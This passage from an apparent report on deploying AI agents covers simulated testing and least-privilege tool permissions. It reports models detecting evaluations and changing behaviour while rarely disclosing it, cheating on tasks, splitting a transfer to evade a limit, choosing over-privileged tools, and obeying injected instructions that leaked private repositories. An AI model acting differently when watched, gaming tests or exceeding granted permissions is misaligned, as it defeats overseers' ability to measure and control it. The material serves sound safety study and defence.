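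The problem is worse for agents, which may make hundreds of calls in a run, each depending on what earlier calls changed. Recreating the earlier state of every outside system is often impractical, and connecting the unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues tried a compromise on about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex. As in ToolEmu, a language model wrote the tool results, but it had four aids:

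- the original run, so that a repeated call could get the same result, including the same error;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could really execute commands;
- a searchable collection of calls and results from other runs;
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed another model one real and one simulated ending of the same run and asked which was real. Without the aids, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

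This is a large improvement on plain emulation, but the judge was a language model, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against it over eight rounds. When they replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. They also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but not the rates later observed. The record of the original run helps less when a new model acts very differently, and new behaviour is what a firm most needs to know about. OpenAI also had a full copy of the code for each of these runs, and a mail-order firm would need the equivalent for its orders, payments and mail.

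A firm without suitable logs can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data, and were right about which of two models would do better 64% of the time. For the mail-order firm, its staff's old correspondence is probably a better source, because it includes complaints about the products the firm sells.

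### Nubank's simulated customers

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers before real customers use them. A language model plays a customer with a goal and a writing style, and responds to the agent. Software intercepts the agent's tool calls and returns invented results, which must stay consistent within a conversation. For example, if the agent looks up the same card twice without doing anything in between, both lookups should return the same result.

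To check the simulator, the bank compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. The simulation correctly identified the best and the worst version but swapped the two in the middle. The real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.74, though with only four versions that could easily be chance. A simpler simulator, made by just prompting a language model, ranked the version that was best in real use as the worst. The simulated customers also wrote too much. They used 50 words or fewer in 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers.

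The bank then used the simulator to choose between versions of a successor agent. The chosen version passed customers to a human unnecessarily in 16.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the first version. In a live trial against the old agent, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points, and a satisfaction score rose by almost 37 points. The new agent also handled more kinds of request than the old one, so these gains can't be attributed to the simulator alone.

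These measures reveal little about harm. A customer who receives a refund she isn't owed will be satisfied and won't ask for a human. The simulation also stops at what Alcobaça and colleagues call the tool boundary. It checks whether the agent calls the right tool with sensible arguments, but it substitutes an invented reply for everything the real system would do next, so it doesn't test for delays, lasting changes or side effects. Such a simulation could not have revealed that PocketOS's token worked on production or that Railway kept the backups in the same volume. To find that out, someone has to test the real service with a spare account.

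### The rule of three

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure, and the size of the gap follows from a short calculation. Suppose each refund goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* test refunds all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The firm wants the largest *p* that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

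After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It relies on ln(1 − *p*) being close to −*p* when *p* is small.

A large retailer that runs 3,000 test refunds without a mistake can therefore be confident only that fewer than about 0.1% will go wrong. If it issues 2,000 refunds a day, up to about two a day could still be wrong. To lower that bound to one bad refund a year, it would need about 2.2 million trials without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 would weaken the estimate only moderately, raising the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, or roughly three bad refunds a day.

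Whether two a day is acceptable depends on the tool. The retailer might write them off at £38 each, but the same test result would be nowhere near good enough for a tool that can delete the order database.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that the checker notices every failure. If the retailer makes its 3,000 trials by running 30 complaints a hundred times each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials, because an agent's repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way. The bound is then close to 10%. If the checker misses half of all bad refunds, the bound for a clean record doubles to 6/*n*.

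Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. To allow for imperfect checking, they assumed that the search would reliably find a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and that there could be up to ten such kinds. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds more frequent than about 20/*n*, or 1 in 35,000 conversations. The rule of three (3/*n*) would have given a limit of 1 in 233,000.

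This method is unlikely to catch very rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Testers can improve their chances by oversampling dangerous situations and correcting for it afterwards, though this works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. If 1% of refunds are above £500, the retailer can use them for half of its trials and then calculate the overall failure rate as 0.01 times the rate for large refunds plus 0.99 times the rate for the rest.

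### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Such recognition is now common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

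Conventional tests are easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records in each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

Testers can't rely on the model to say when it has recognised a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11%. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's December article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let a monitor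 catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This also matters for deployment simulation, because several of its labels depend on the model's written reasoning being honest.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters less if it behaves the same anyway. To measure how often this awareness affects behavior, Anthropic has an investigator review test transcripts using tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether the awareness shaped a real choice. It did in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the choices changed or in which direction.

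Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more frequent, and that adding awareness made it less frequent. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative because it comes from a few days' work.

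OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite gap. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, and all six behaved less safely in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model what the test was for changed the results substantially, while telling it that it was in a test made no significant difference. True and false statements of the purpose shifted results in opposite directions. The gap was widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

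The two findings may fit together. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned a test but also stated that it measured behaviour, a strong hint about its purpose. On this reading, a model that detects a possible test tries to do what the testers seem to want. If the mail-order assistant treats a trial as a test of helpfulness, it may pay a refund it would refuse in real use. If it treats the trial as a test of honesty, it may refuse a refund it would otherwise pay. The firm can't correct for this by adding a safety margin, because it doesn't know the direction of the error.

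An organization can make its trial of a model look like ordinary work. In OpenAI's replayed conversations, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use, whereas in conventional tests they were up to several hundred times those levels or more. Realistic material therefore removes most of the obvious signs of a test, but some models may still find the rest. The measurements also concern GPT-5.2, which is far from the newest model.

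### What a delay costs

Every day of testing is a day on which staff answer complaints that the assistant could have handled. Let *q* be the probability that the assistant has a serious fault, *s* the probability that the test finds it, *L* the loss before anyone would otherwise notice, and *C* the cost of the test and the wait. For the firm, the test pays for itself if

*q s L* > *C*.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the assistant sends 2% of refunds to the wrong person. At 500 refunds a day, this fault costs £380 a day, or £11,400 if nobody notices for a month. A test of 300 realistic refunds would almost certainly reveal the fault if the copied systems reproduced it, since the chance of missing it would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. They may not reproduce it, so take *s*, the chance that the test reveals the fault if it exists, as 80%. The test is then worth about £2,700 (30% × 80% × £11,400).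 If the assistant saves £300 a day, a three-day test is clearly worthwhile because it costs only £900 in lost savings, but a two-week test costs £4,200, which is more than it is worth.

The formula counts only the firm's own money and leaves out the harm to the customer whose address went to a stranger. This is a reason to test for longer than the formula alone would justify. For a tool that only looks up opening hours, *L* is so small that an afternoon of testing may be enough.

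Faster testing weakens the objection. Nubank's simulator produced 100 conversations in under ten minutes. The bank needed about 21 days per version for its old agent and 4.4 days for the new one, although its engineers had also gained experience in between. Most of the work was keeping the simulated tools consistent with the real ones. However, some outside testers told Axios that the companies developing the most powerful models were giving them far less time to study models before release, while the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

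### Tools that no test has covered

An affordance is a way of acting that a model gains from outside, such as a new tool. In 2024 researchers knew very little about how risk grows with the number and variety of a model's affordances, or how it depends on the model's underlying ability. They also had no reliable way to show that a given model could use a given tool safely. Sandboxes took a long time to build, and emulators, though quick, did not accurately reproduce how real tools behave.

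Testing methods have improved. A language model with access to records of old runs and real code can imitate tools well enough that another model does not distinguish them from real ones. When Nubank was looking for a replacement model, it screened 29 configurations of an agent in 16,000 simulated conversations. Experiments have also shown that the mere presence of tools can make a model less likely to refuse.

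Nobody has found a rule that predicts the risk of a fifth tool from tests of the first four. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are no evidence that the forecasts would hold if a model's abilities changed suddenly. Risk is hard to predict partly because tools can be combined. Four tools form six pairs and ten form 45, before counting longer chains. If the mail-order firm adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, it creates four new pairs. An attacker might use the new tool to redirect a parcel, then have the assistant email the real customer that everything is on schedule.

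Old records are also least useful for testing a new tool. None of the firm's replayed conversations contains a call to the address tool, and customers will make new kinds of requests once they learn that the assistant can change addresses. The firm has to write its own scenarios for that tool, including hostile ones, and its first reliable figures on how often the assistant misuses it will come from use by real customers.

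## Limiting permissions to what a task needs

A firm that can't predict how a model will use a new tool can still limit what the tool can do. If the payment key can only refund the price of the order in question, a fault that every test missed costs the firm no more than that price. Security engineers call this least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle, as quoted in *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is that every program should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege is a right to do a particular thing to a particular object, such as reading one order or paying money to one card.

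Limiting permissions helps regardless of why the model goes wrong. An assistant whose API key cannot refund other people's orders won't refund them even if it misreads a number or a stranger tricks it into misusing its access (the confused deputy problem). But the limit does not improve the model's judgement, so the firm still bears any harm the permitted actions cause.

Organisations seldom limit permissions to what a task needs, even for ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a code-hosting site, in which 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

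### Why agents are harder to limit

A payroll program does the same job every month, so an engineer can work out which permissions it needs by reading its code. An agent receives its task in plain language, and the model chooses tools as it runs, so a permission needed for one customer's request may be excessive for the next.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The usual broad permission gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (project folder) the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools there. According to a report they cite, an agent followed a malicious instruction in a public repository and published the contents of its user's private repositories. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented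 this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository, so someone who doesn't want to issue a new token several times a day will end up issuing a broad one.

The same action can be right for one request and wrong for another, so a list of banned actions isn't enough to limit an agent to what its task needs. Wu and colleagues studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. One skill records a user's working sessions and draws a chart of them. When the user asks only for last week's chart, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside account and to collect the computer's network settings and command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked for that. The researchers counted an action as excessive if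 the request did not authorise it or if the task succeeded without it. They found that 6,590 of 68,312 skills, just under 10%, led to at least one excessive action.

There may also be no single smallest set of rights. Suppose the mail-order assistant could settle a complaint by reading either one customer's full record or the delivery status of every order with the names removed. Either would be enough, and neither set of rights includes the other, so the principle alone can't decide between them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope, a system that searches for the smallest sufficient permissions, settles such choices by minimising a cost function, and that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the answer is unique. Whoever sets the costs has to decide which loss the firm would rather avoid.

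### Where a firm can cut rights

The harness can leave the refund tool out of the prompt until the assistant has looked up the order. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, point out that an agent doesn't need a sending tool while it summarises a stranger's email. Their method shows the model a risky tool only if the task requires it and a trusted check has recorded a fact such as "recipient confirmed". In controlled tests, this stopped injected instructions from triggering the hidden tools, and the agents still completed tasks that legitimately needed them. The harness has to reject calls to tools it hasn't listed, because a model can still write their names. Hostile text must also be unable to set the recorded fact, because the protection collapsed in tests that allowed this.

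A harness can refuse some calls to a tool even when the model can see that tool. For example, it might refuse a refund call if the customer in the conversation doesn't own the order, or if the assistant has already paid a refund in this run. Developers often have to add these checks themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software kits for building agents and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but do not, by default, check whether each call is authorised.

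The firm can also restrict the arguments, so that the assistant can refund only a particular order, up to a set amount, to the card that paid for it. A £100 cap on the refund key alone would still allow a £100 refund on a £38 teapot.

Limits on the data a tool returns are easy to overlook. The payment company may answer a refund request with a full record that includes the customer's name, billing address and part of her card number. The harness can cut this down to "paid" and a reference number before adding it to the prompt, so that the model has no address to leak. If the firm has to post a replacement teapot, ordinary code can send the address straight to the label printer.

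Finally, an agent may start another agent, called a sub-agent, to do part of its work. If the assistant asks a sub-agent to judge whether a photograph shows a broken teapot, the sub-agent needs the photograph but not a payment key. The coding system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sets a ceiling on rights for the whole task before any agent reads outside files or tool results, so a hostile file can't raise it. Sub-agents can only receive rights below that ceiling.

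### A refund rule at work

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a small language for writing such limits. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and lists conditions on its arguments. A rule for the broken teapot could look like this:

```
allow issue_refund when { order_id == "48213", amount <= 38.00 }
```

The harness fills in the order number and the price from the order database. When the model produces a refund call, the checking program refuses it if any rule forbids it or if no rule allows it. The checking program is ordinary code, so it always gives the same answer for the same call under the same rules, regardless of how the model arrived at the call.

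If the model requests a refund of £38.00 on order 48213, no rule forbids the call, the amount is within the limit and the order number matches, so the harness sends the request to the payment company. If the model swaps two digits and requests the refund on order 48231, which belongs to another customer, the amount is still within the limit but the order number doesn't match. The checker finds no rule that allows the call, so the harness blocks it and returns the reason to the model, which can try again with the right number. The harness would also block a £6 postage refund on the customer's old order of tea towels, because that order number doesn't match either.

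The rule still allows duplicate payments. If the model repeats the correct call, both conditions hold again and the customer receives £76. To prevent this, the harness has to delete the rule after the first payment or keep a running total. Llama got round the simulated bank's limit in a similar way, by splitting a transfer in two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limiting the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved problems.

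### Who decides what a task needs

A person or a system has to choose the order number, the amount and the list of tools. The main designs differ in when this choice happens and in what the firm has to trust.

| Design | When the rights are set | What the firm has to trust | What software enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role | When the firm installs the agent | Whoever defined the role | The same rights in every run |
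| Credential per task | At the start of each task | The program that predicts what the task needs | Rights that end with the task |
| Rules checked at each call | At the start, with updates during the run | The checker, and whoever approves wider rules | The tool and arguments of each call |
| Rights derived from the request | When the user submits the request | The translation of the request, and its wording | A match between each call and the request |

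A fixed role takes the least work to set up, and firms already use roles for their staff. But a support role has to include every permission needed for the hardest complaint of the year, so the assistant has all of them even when it answers a question about opening hours.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a permission can do damage. If the token that the PocketOS agent found had expired when Crane finished the job he created it for, it would no longer have worked. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege for as long as an agent holds a permission, because an agent can keep permissions it no longer needs even when every call it makes is properly authorised.

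#### Roles and task credentials compared

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much task credentials add to fixed roles. The test used an invented company with six departments, 15 permissions and 600 tasks, each labelled with the permissions it required. Each permission had a weight from 1 to 3 based on its risk, for a total of 31. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks to predict the required permissions from a task's description, and tested it on the other 100.

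Compared with an agent that holds every permission, fixed roles removed 27.9% of the weight, and roles and the predictor together removed 84.4%. This measure also counts the removal of permissions that a task needs, so an agent with no permissions would score 100%. In 23% of the test tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed.

In the study, the predictor on its own left the average task with 4.89 of the original 31 points, while fixed roles left 22.35. Only 0.53 of the predictor's 4.89 points were unnecessary, so the tasks needed at least 4.36 points on average, and even a perfect predictor could not have removed more than about 86% of the original points. The predictor removed nearly all of the surplus, but it also removed some rights that the agent needed.

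Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model given six worked examples and no special training, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 21% and 23% for the small model at comparable settings. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a necessary permission, and precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 kinds of permission) should be at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. An attacker who can alter the task's description can get the predictor to grant more permissions, so a firm should not use a customer's email as that description.

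#### Rules that change during a run

In Progent, a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before it has read anything from outside. It then proposes changes as results come in. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A program called a solver, which can settle logical questions of this kind with certainty, checks whether

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new policy *P*′ allows nothing that the old one refused. If so, the change takes effect at once. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. Narrowing the refund rule from all of a customer's orders to order 48213 would go through automatically, but adding a tool that emails strangers would not.

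Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, the set of simulated accounts with planted attacks, using GPT-4o as the agent. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another set of attacks, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents remained about as good at their ordinary tasks. These results assume a careless user who approves every wider policy. In AgentDojo tests where a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of changes needed approval.

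The tests leave out attacks that use only the permissions the task needs. For example, the researchers removed two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised Progent's reliance on a language model to filter hostile instructions when it updates the rules. The solver addresses part of this problem, because a deceived model can no longer widen the policy unnoticed. But a deceived model can still trigger a request for wider permissions, which the user may approve.

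#### Rights taken from the request itself

Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise a program to act on their account without giving it their password. Its permissions are called scopes. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) objects that a scope typically authorises a kind of action, such as transferring money, even when the user wanted only one transfer of $100 to Bob. Finer scopes don't help much, because the right amount may depend on something the agent has yet to look up, such as the account balance when the user wants to send a quarter of it.

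The PAuth system has each service work out for itself which calls the user's request implies. The user signs the request so the agent can't alter it. If the service is a bank, for example, a language model there translates the request into a short program, and ordinary code reduces the program to a formula for the call the bank should expect. The bank also signs the results it returns, so it can later check that a number came from its own records and that the agent didn't make it up.

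One of their test requests includes the sentence "refund that 10.00 I just got from my friend" but doesn't give the friend's account number. The bank's formula requires a payment of exactly 10.00 to whoever sent that amount, as shown in the bank's signed list of recent transactions. If the agent names another recipient, the bank stops the call and asks the user.

PAuth stopped all 634 calls that the researchers had designed to depart from the user's request. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 legitimate tasks passed without a question and the other 29 led to questions. After the researchers reworded the vague tasks, all 100 passed without a question. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model. Sharma and colleagues concede that the tasks were favourable, since most were clear and every necessary tool was available. The services also have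 to run a language model, which may mistranslate a harder request, and they can read what the user asked for.

The mail-order firm has a more basic difficulty because its requests come from customers, who have no authority to spend the firm's money. Deriving rights from a request works when the person asking owns what is at stake, as a bank's customer does. For refunds, the rights have to come from the firm's policy and the order record, which are the sources of the teapot rule's two conditions.

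Other systems require less from the services. MiniScope chooses among existing OAuth scopes, using the fact that some contain others, so it can't limit a refund to £38 if the payment company offers no such scope. AgenTRIM, which Roy Betser and colleagues published in 2026, examines an agent's code and past runs to find which tools the agent actually has, then filters those tools at each step and checks the calls. The firm has to trust that this examination found every tool.

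### Whether models choose modest rights

These controls would matter less if models reliably picked the least powerful tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. In each, the agent had three tools with modest rights and three with broad rights, any of which could do the task. The modest tools sometimes failed for reasons unrelated to rights, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before trying all the modest ones.

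Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made models much more likely to choose broad tools. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. Some of these late switches are defensible, since an employee whose first two methods had failed might also skip the third. In real use, though, a brief network fault would be enough to make an agent use an administrator's tool.

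Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Ministral-8B's rate fell slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%. Telling models to prefer tools with fewer privileges and to retry before escalating helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Training models specifically to avoid over-privileged choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% of scenarios with almost no loss on general tests.

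#### Reading more than the question requires

Agents can also use more tools than a task needs, even when none of the tools is especially powerful. For example, a user who asks for her bank balance needs one look-up, but an agent may also fetch her transactions and savings. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 720 requests in eight fields, including banking and healthcare, and tests seven models on it. Each request came in a precise, a moderate and a vague version, all of which called for the same minimal set of tools.

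The models called about as many tools as they needed when the wording was precise, but 2.7 times as many when it was vague. Averaged over all requests, the ratio of tools called to tools needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also missed more of the tools it needed than any other model. Making the models' output less random had no measurable effect.

Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation from decision theory. Let *c*⁻ be the cost of leaving out a tool that the task needs, and *c*⁺ the cost of calling one that it doesn't. An agent that minimises its expected cost calls a tool whenever the probability that the task needs it exceeds

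τ = *c*⁺ / (*c*⁻ + *c*⁺).

If omitting a necessary tool is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the threshold τ is 0.1, and the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being useful. When a request is vague, many tools exceed that threshold. The researchers offer this as an interpretation and did not measure how heavily the models internally weigh each error.

Listing the permitted tools in the prompt solved the problem when the list contained only the tools the task needed. The ratio fell to 0.96, and the models still called 95% of the tools they needed. When the list also included spare tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many were added. A support role with slightly more access than it needs may therefore still lead to unnecessary look-ups.

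The researchers also had models check their own plans on the less precise requests. When the models only had to justify each planned call, the ratio rose from 2.28 to 2.42 because they found reasons for the extra calls. When they also had to delete the calls they couldn't justify, the ratio fell to 1.68, but the share of necessary tools they called dropped from 94% to 89%.

The benchmark uses a very literal reading of the user's words, so some of these extra calls may be welcome. People who judged 340 of them rated 71% unwanted, 12% wanted and the rest neutral. For vague requests, the share of wanted calls rose to 16%.

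### Requests too vague to scope

A customer who writes "Please sort out my order" hasn't specified a refund, an amount or even which order. A firm can give the assistant enough permissions for every plausible meaning, but the models in OverAct would probably use many of them, and the task stalls if the firm grants too few. Asking the customer what she wants is often better. In OverAct, instructing the models to ask for clarification lowered the ratio to 1.09. The models then called only 74% of the necessary tools, but the benchmark unfairly counted every question as a failure to act, even though asking would work in a real conversation.

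For the mail-order firm, vagueness matters most before the assistant has a write tool. The assistant can start with read access to the customer's own orders, find out what went wrong, and receive a refund rule only once the order and price are known. If the customer could mean several orders, the harness has no number to put in the rule, so the assistant has to ask.

### Harm within the permitted scope

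The teapot rule checks the order number and the price, but it can't establish that the teapot is broken. A customer who lies, or who hides an instruction in his email, can still get £38 for an intact teapot. Iyer and Babu list similar gaps in their method, including misuse of a tool after proper authorisation and bad arguments to an authorised tool. Progent had some failures of this sort in its tests on ASB, because the rule-writing model allowed attackers' tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules blocked all of those attacks.

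The firm can narrow the gap by adding conditions that software can check, such as a delivery within the last 30 days or no earlier damage claim at the same address. Each condition also excludes some honest customers. Past a certain point, accepting a few false claims of £38 costs less than writing more rules.

### Harmless calls that combine badly

Checking each call separately can also miss harmful combinations, such as one tool looking up an address and another sending it on. Revoking the assistant's look-up permission before giving it the sending tool doesn't help, because the address is still in the prompt.

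Parkinson and colleagues propose to track what an agent has already been exposed to. In their scheme, an agent holds few rights at rest and borrows others for a limited time, paying from a budget. The organisation names combinations that no session may hold, such as hostile input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. If φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has, the price of a further right is multiplied by

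*s* = 1 / (1 − φ).

The price rises by half if the session has one of the three properties and triples if it has two, and the software does not let a session acquire the third. A session keeps a property even after the agent gives up the right that brought it, until the firm discards the session's prompt. The proposal includes no measurements, and nobody has shown that a model would respond sensibly to such prices.

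Strictly applied, the ban would rule out the mail-order assistant, which reads strangers' emails, sees customers' orders and sends replies. The firm could instead restrict one of these three abilities. For example, the harness could send every reply to the email address on the order, whatever address the model supplies. The assistant then couldn't use the sending tool to give one customer's details to an outsider, but it could still put them in a reply to the wrong customer unless the look-up tool is limited to the orders of the person who wrote.

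*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions a company divides among several agents may add up to more than any one of them holds. If one agent reads orders, another sends newsletters, and the two can exchange messages, the company should review them as a single agent.

Banning combinations of permissions in advance can block legitimate tasks. Noyan added rules that removed one of two permissions whenever an agent held a dangerous pair, such as reading a database and making web requests. When the predictor was working, the rules never fired. With the predictor off and only fixed roles in place, they cut the risk weight of three departments' roles by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions. Checking for the pair when an agent tries to use the second permission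 should avoid nearly all of these refusals, although Noyan did not test this.

### When refusals lead people to grant everything

False refusals can defeat the purpose of limiting permissions. If the mail-order firm withheld a necessary right as often as Noyan's combined system did, 115 of its 500 daily complaints would stall. Staff would have to finish them by hand or grant the missing right each time, and someone would probably soon widen the role to stop the interruptions. The assistant would then have more rights than under a moderately generous role that nobody felt the need to change.

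The firm should therefore record refusals of legitimate calls as carefully as it records attacks, and check which permission caused them. Often the permission is too coarse. In Noyan's test, a single permission to read databases covered both harmless and sensitive data, and accounted for a third of the remaining excess risk. In a trial calculation, replacing the predictor's decision on external email with a fixed list reduced the share of tasks that lacked a needed permission from 21% to 18%, and also made the granted permissions more precise. The mail-order firm could split "issue refunds" into "refund this order up to its price" and "refund anything else", and give the assistant only the first.

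## Human approval and supervision

The mail-order firm's rule caps refunds at the price of the order, but some honest customers deserve more. If the teapot in a £38 order leaked and ruined a £60 tablecloth, the harness would block a £98 refund. To make exceptions for such customers, firms usually add an approval gate, which leaves the decision to an employee. The gate protects the firm only if the employee spots the bad requests. In the studies that measured this in 2026, people missed many bad requests, and missed most of them when they were rare.

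### Four forms of supervision

The agent can stop before every write call, or every call of a chosen kind, and wait for an employee to approve it. She can prevent any single mistake this way, but a run of fifty steps may interrupt her dozens of times.

A reviewer can approve a plan instead of each call. The agent first lists what it intends to do, such as "look up the order, refund £98, send an apology", and one decision covers the whole run. However, a plan can't include what the agent has yet to find out, and the harness has to check that the later calls match the plan.

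A supervisor can also watch the agent work and interrupt it when necessary. She has to interrupt before the action finishes, and nobody could have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS this way. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, supervising made participants less likely to fall for these designs, mainly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they looked less closely at the pages themselves.

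A user can also review the work afterwards. This suits a draft better than a refund, which may be hard to reverse. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) nevertheless describes checking at the end as the dominant practice. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the 48 people in the earlier paper's user study preferred to confirm at points along the way.

Developers combine these forms of supervision. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that they also set limits beforehand, and that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code is correct. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the form of supervision affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

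### From operator to observer

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the role they leave to the user. The table applies the paper's five roles to a complaint.

| Level | User's role | How the firm would handle a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee does the work and asks the assistant for help, such as a summary |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share the work, and the employee can take over any step |
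| 3 | Consultant | The assistant plans and acts, and asks the employee for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The assistant works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The assistant does everything, and the employee can only read the log or switch it off |

The five roles belong to an older tradition of ranking machines by what they leave to a person. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. At one of the middle levels, the computer acts only if the person approves, and at the next it acts unless the person stops it in time.

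Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose a system's level of autonomy separately from the model's ability. A very capable model can still work at a low level if the harness makes it consult someone before each step. But the levels describe the system's design, and people don't always perform the role it gives them. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers. An approver who allows every request without reading it has less influence than an observer, who might read the log.

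### What an approver needs

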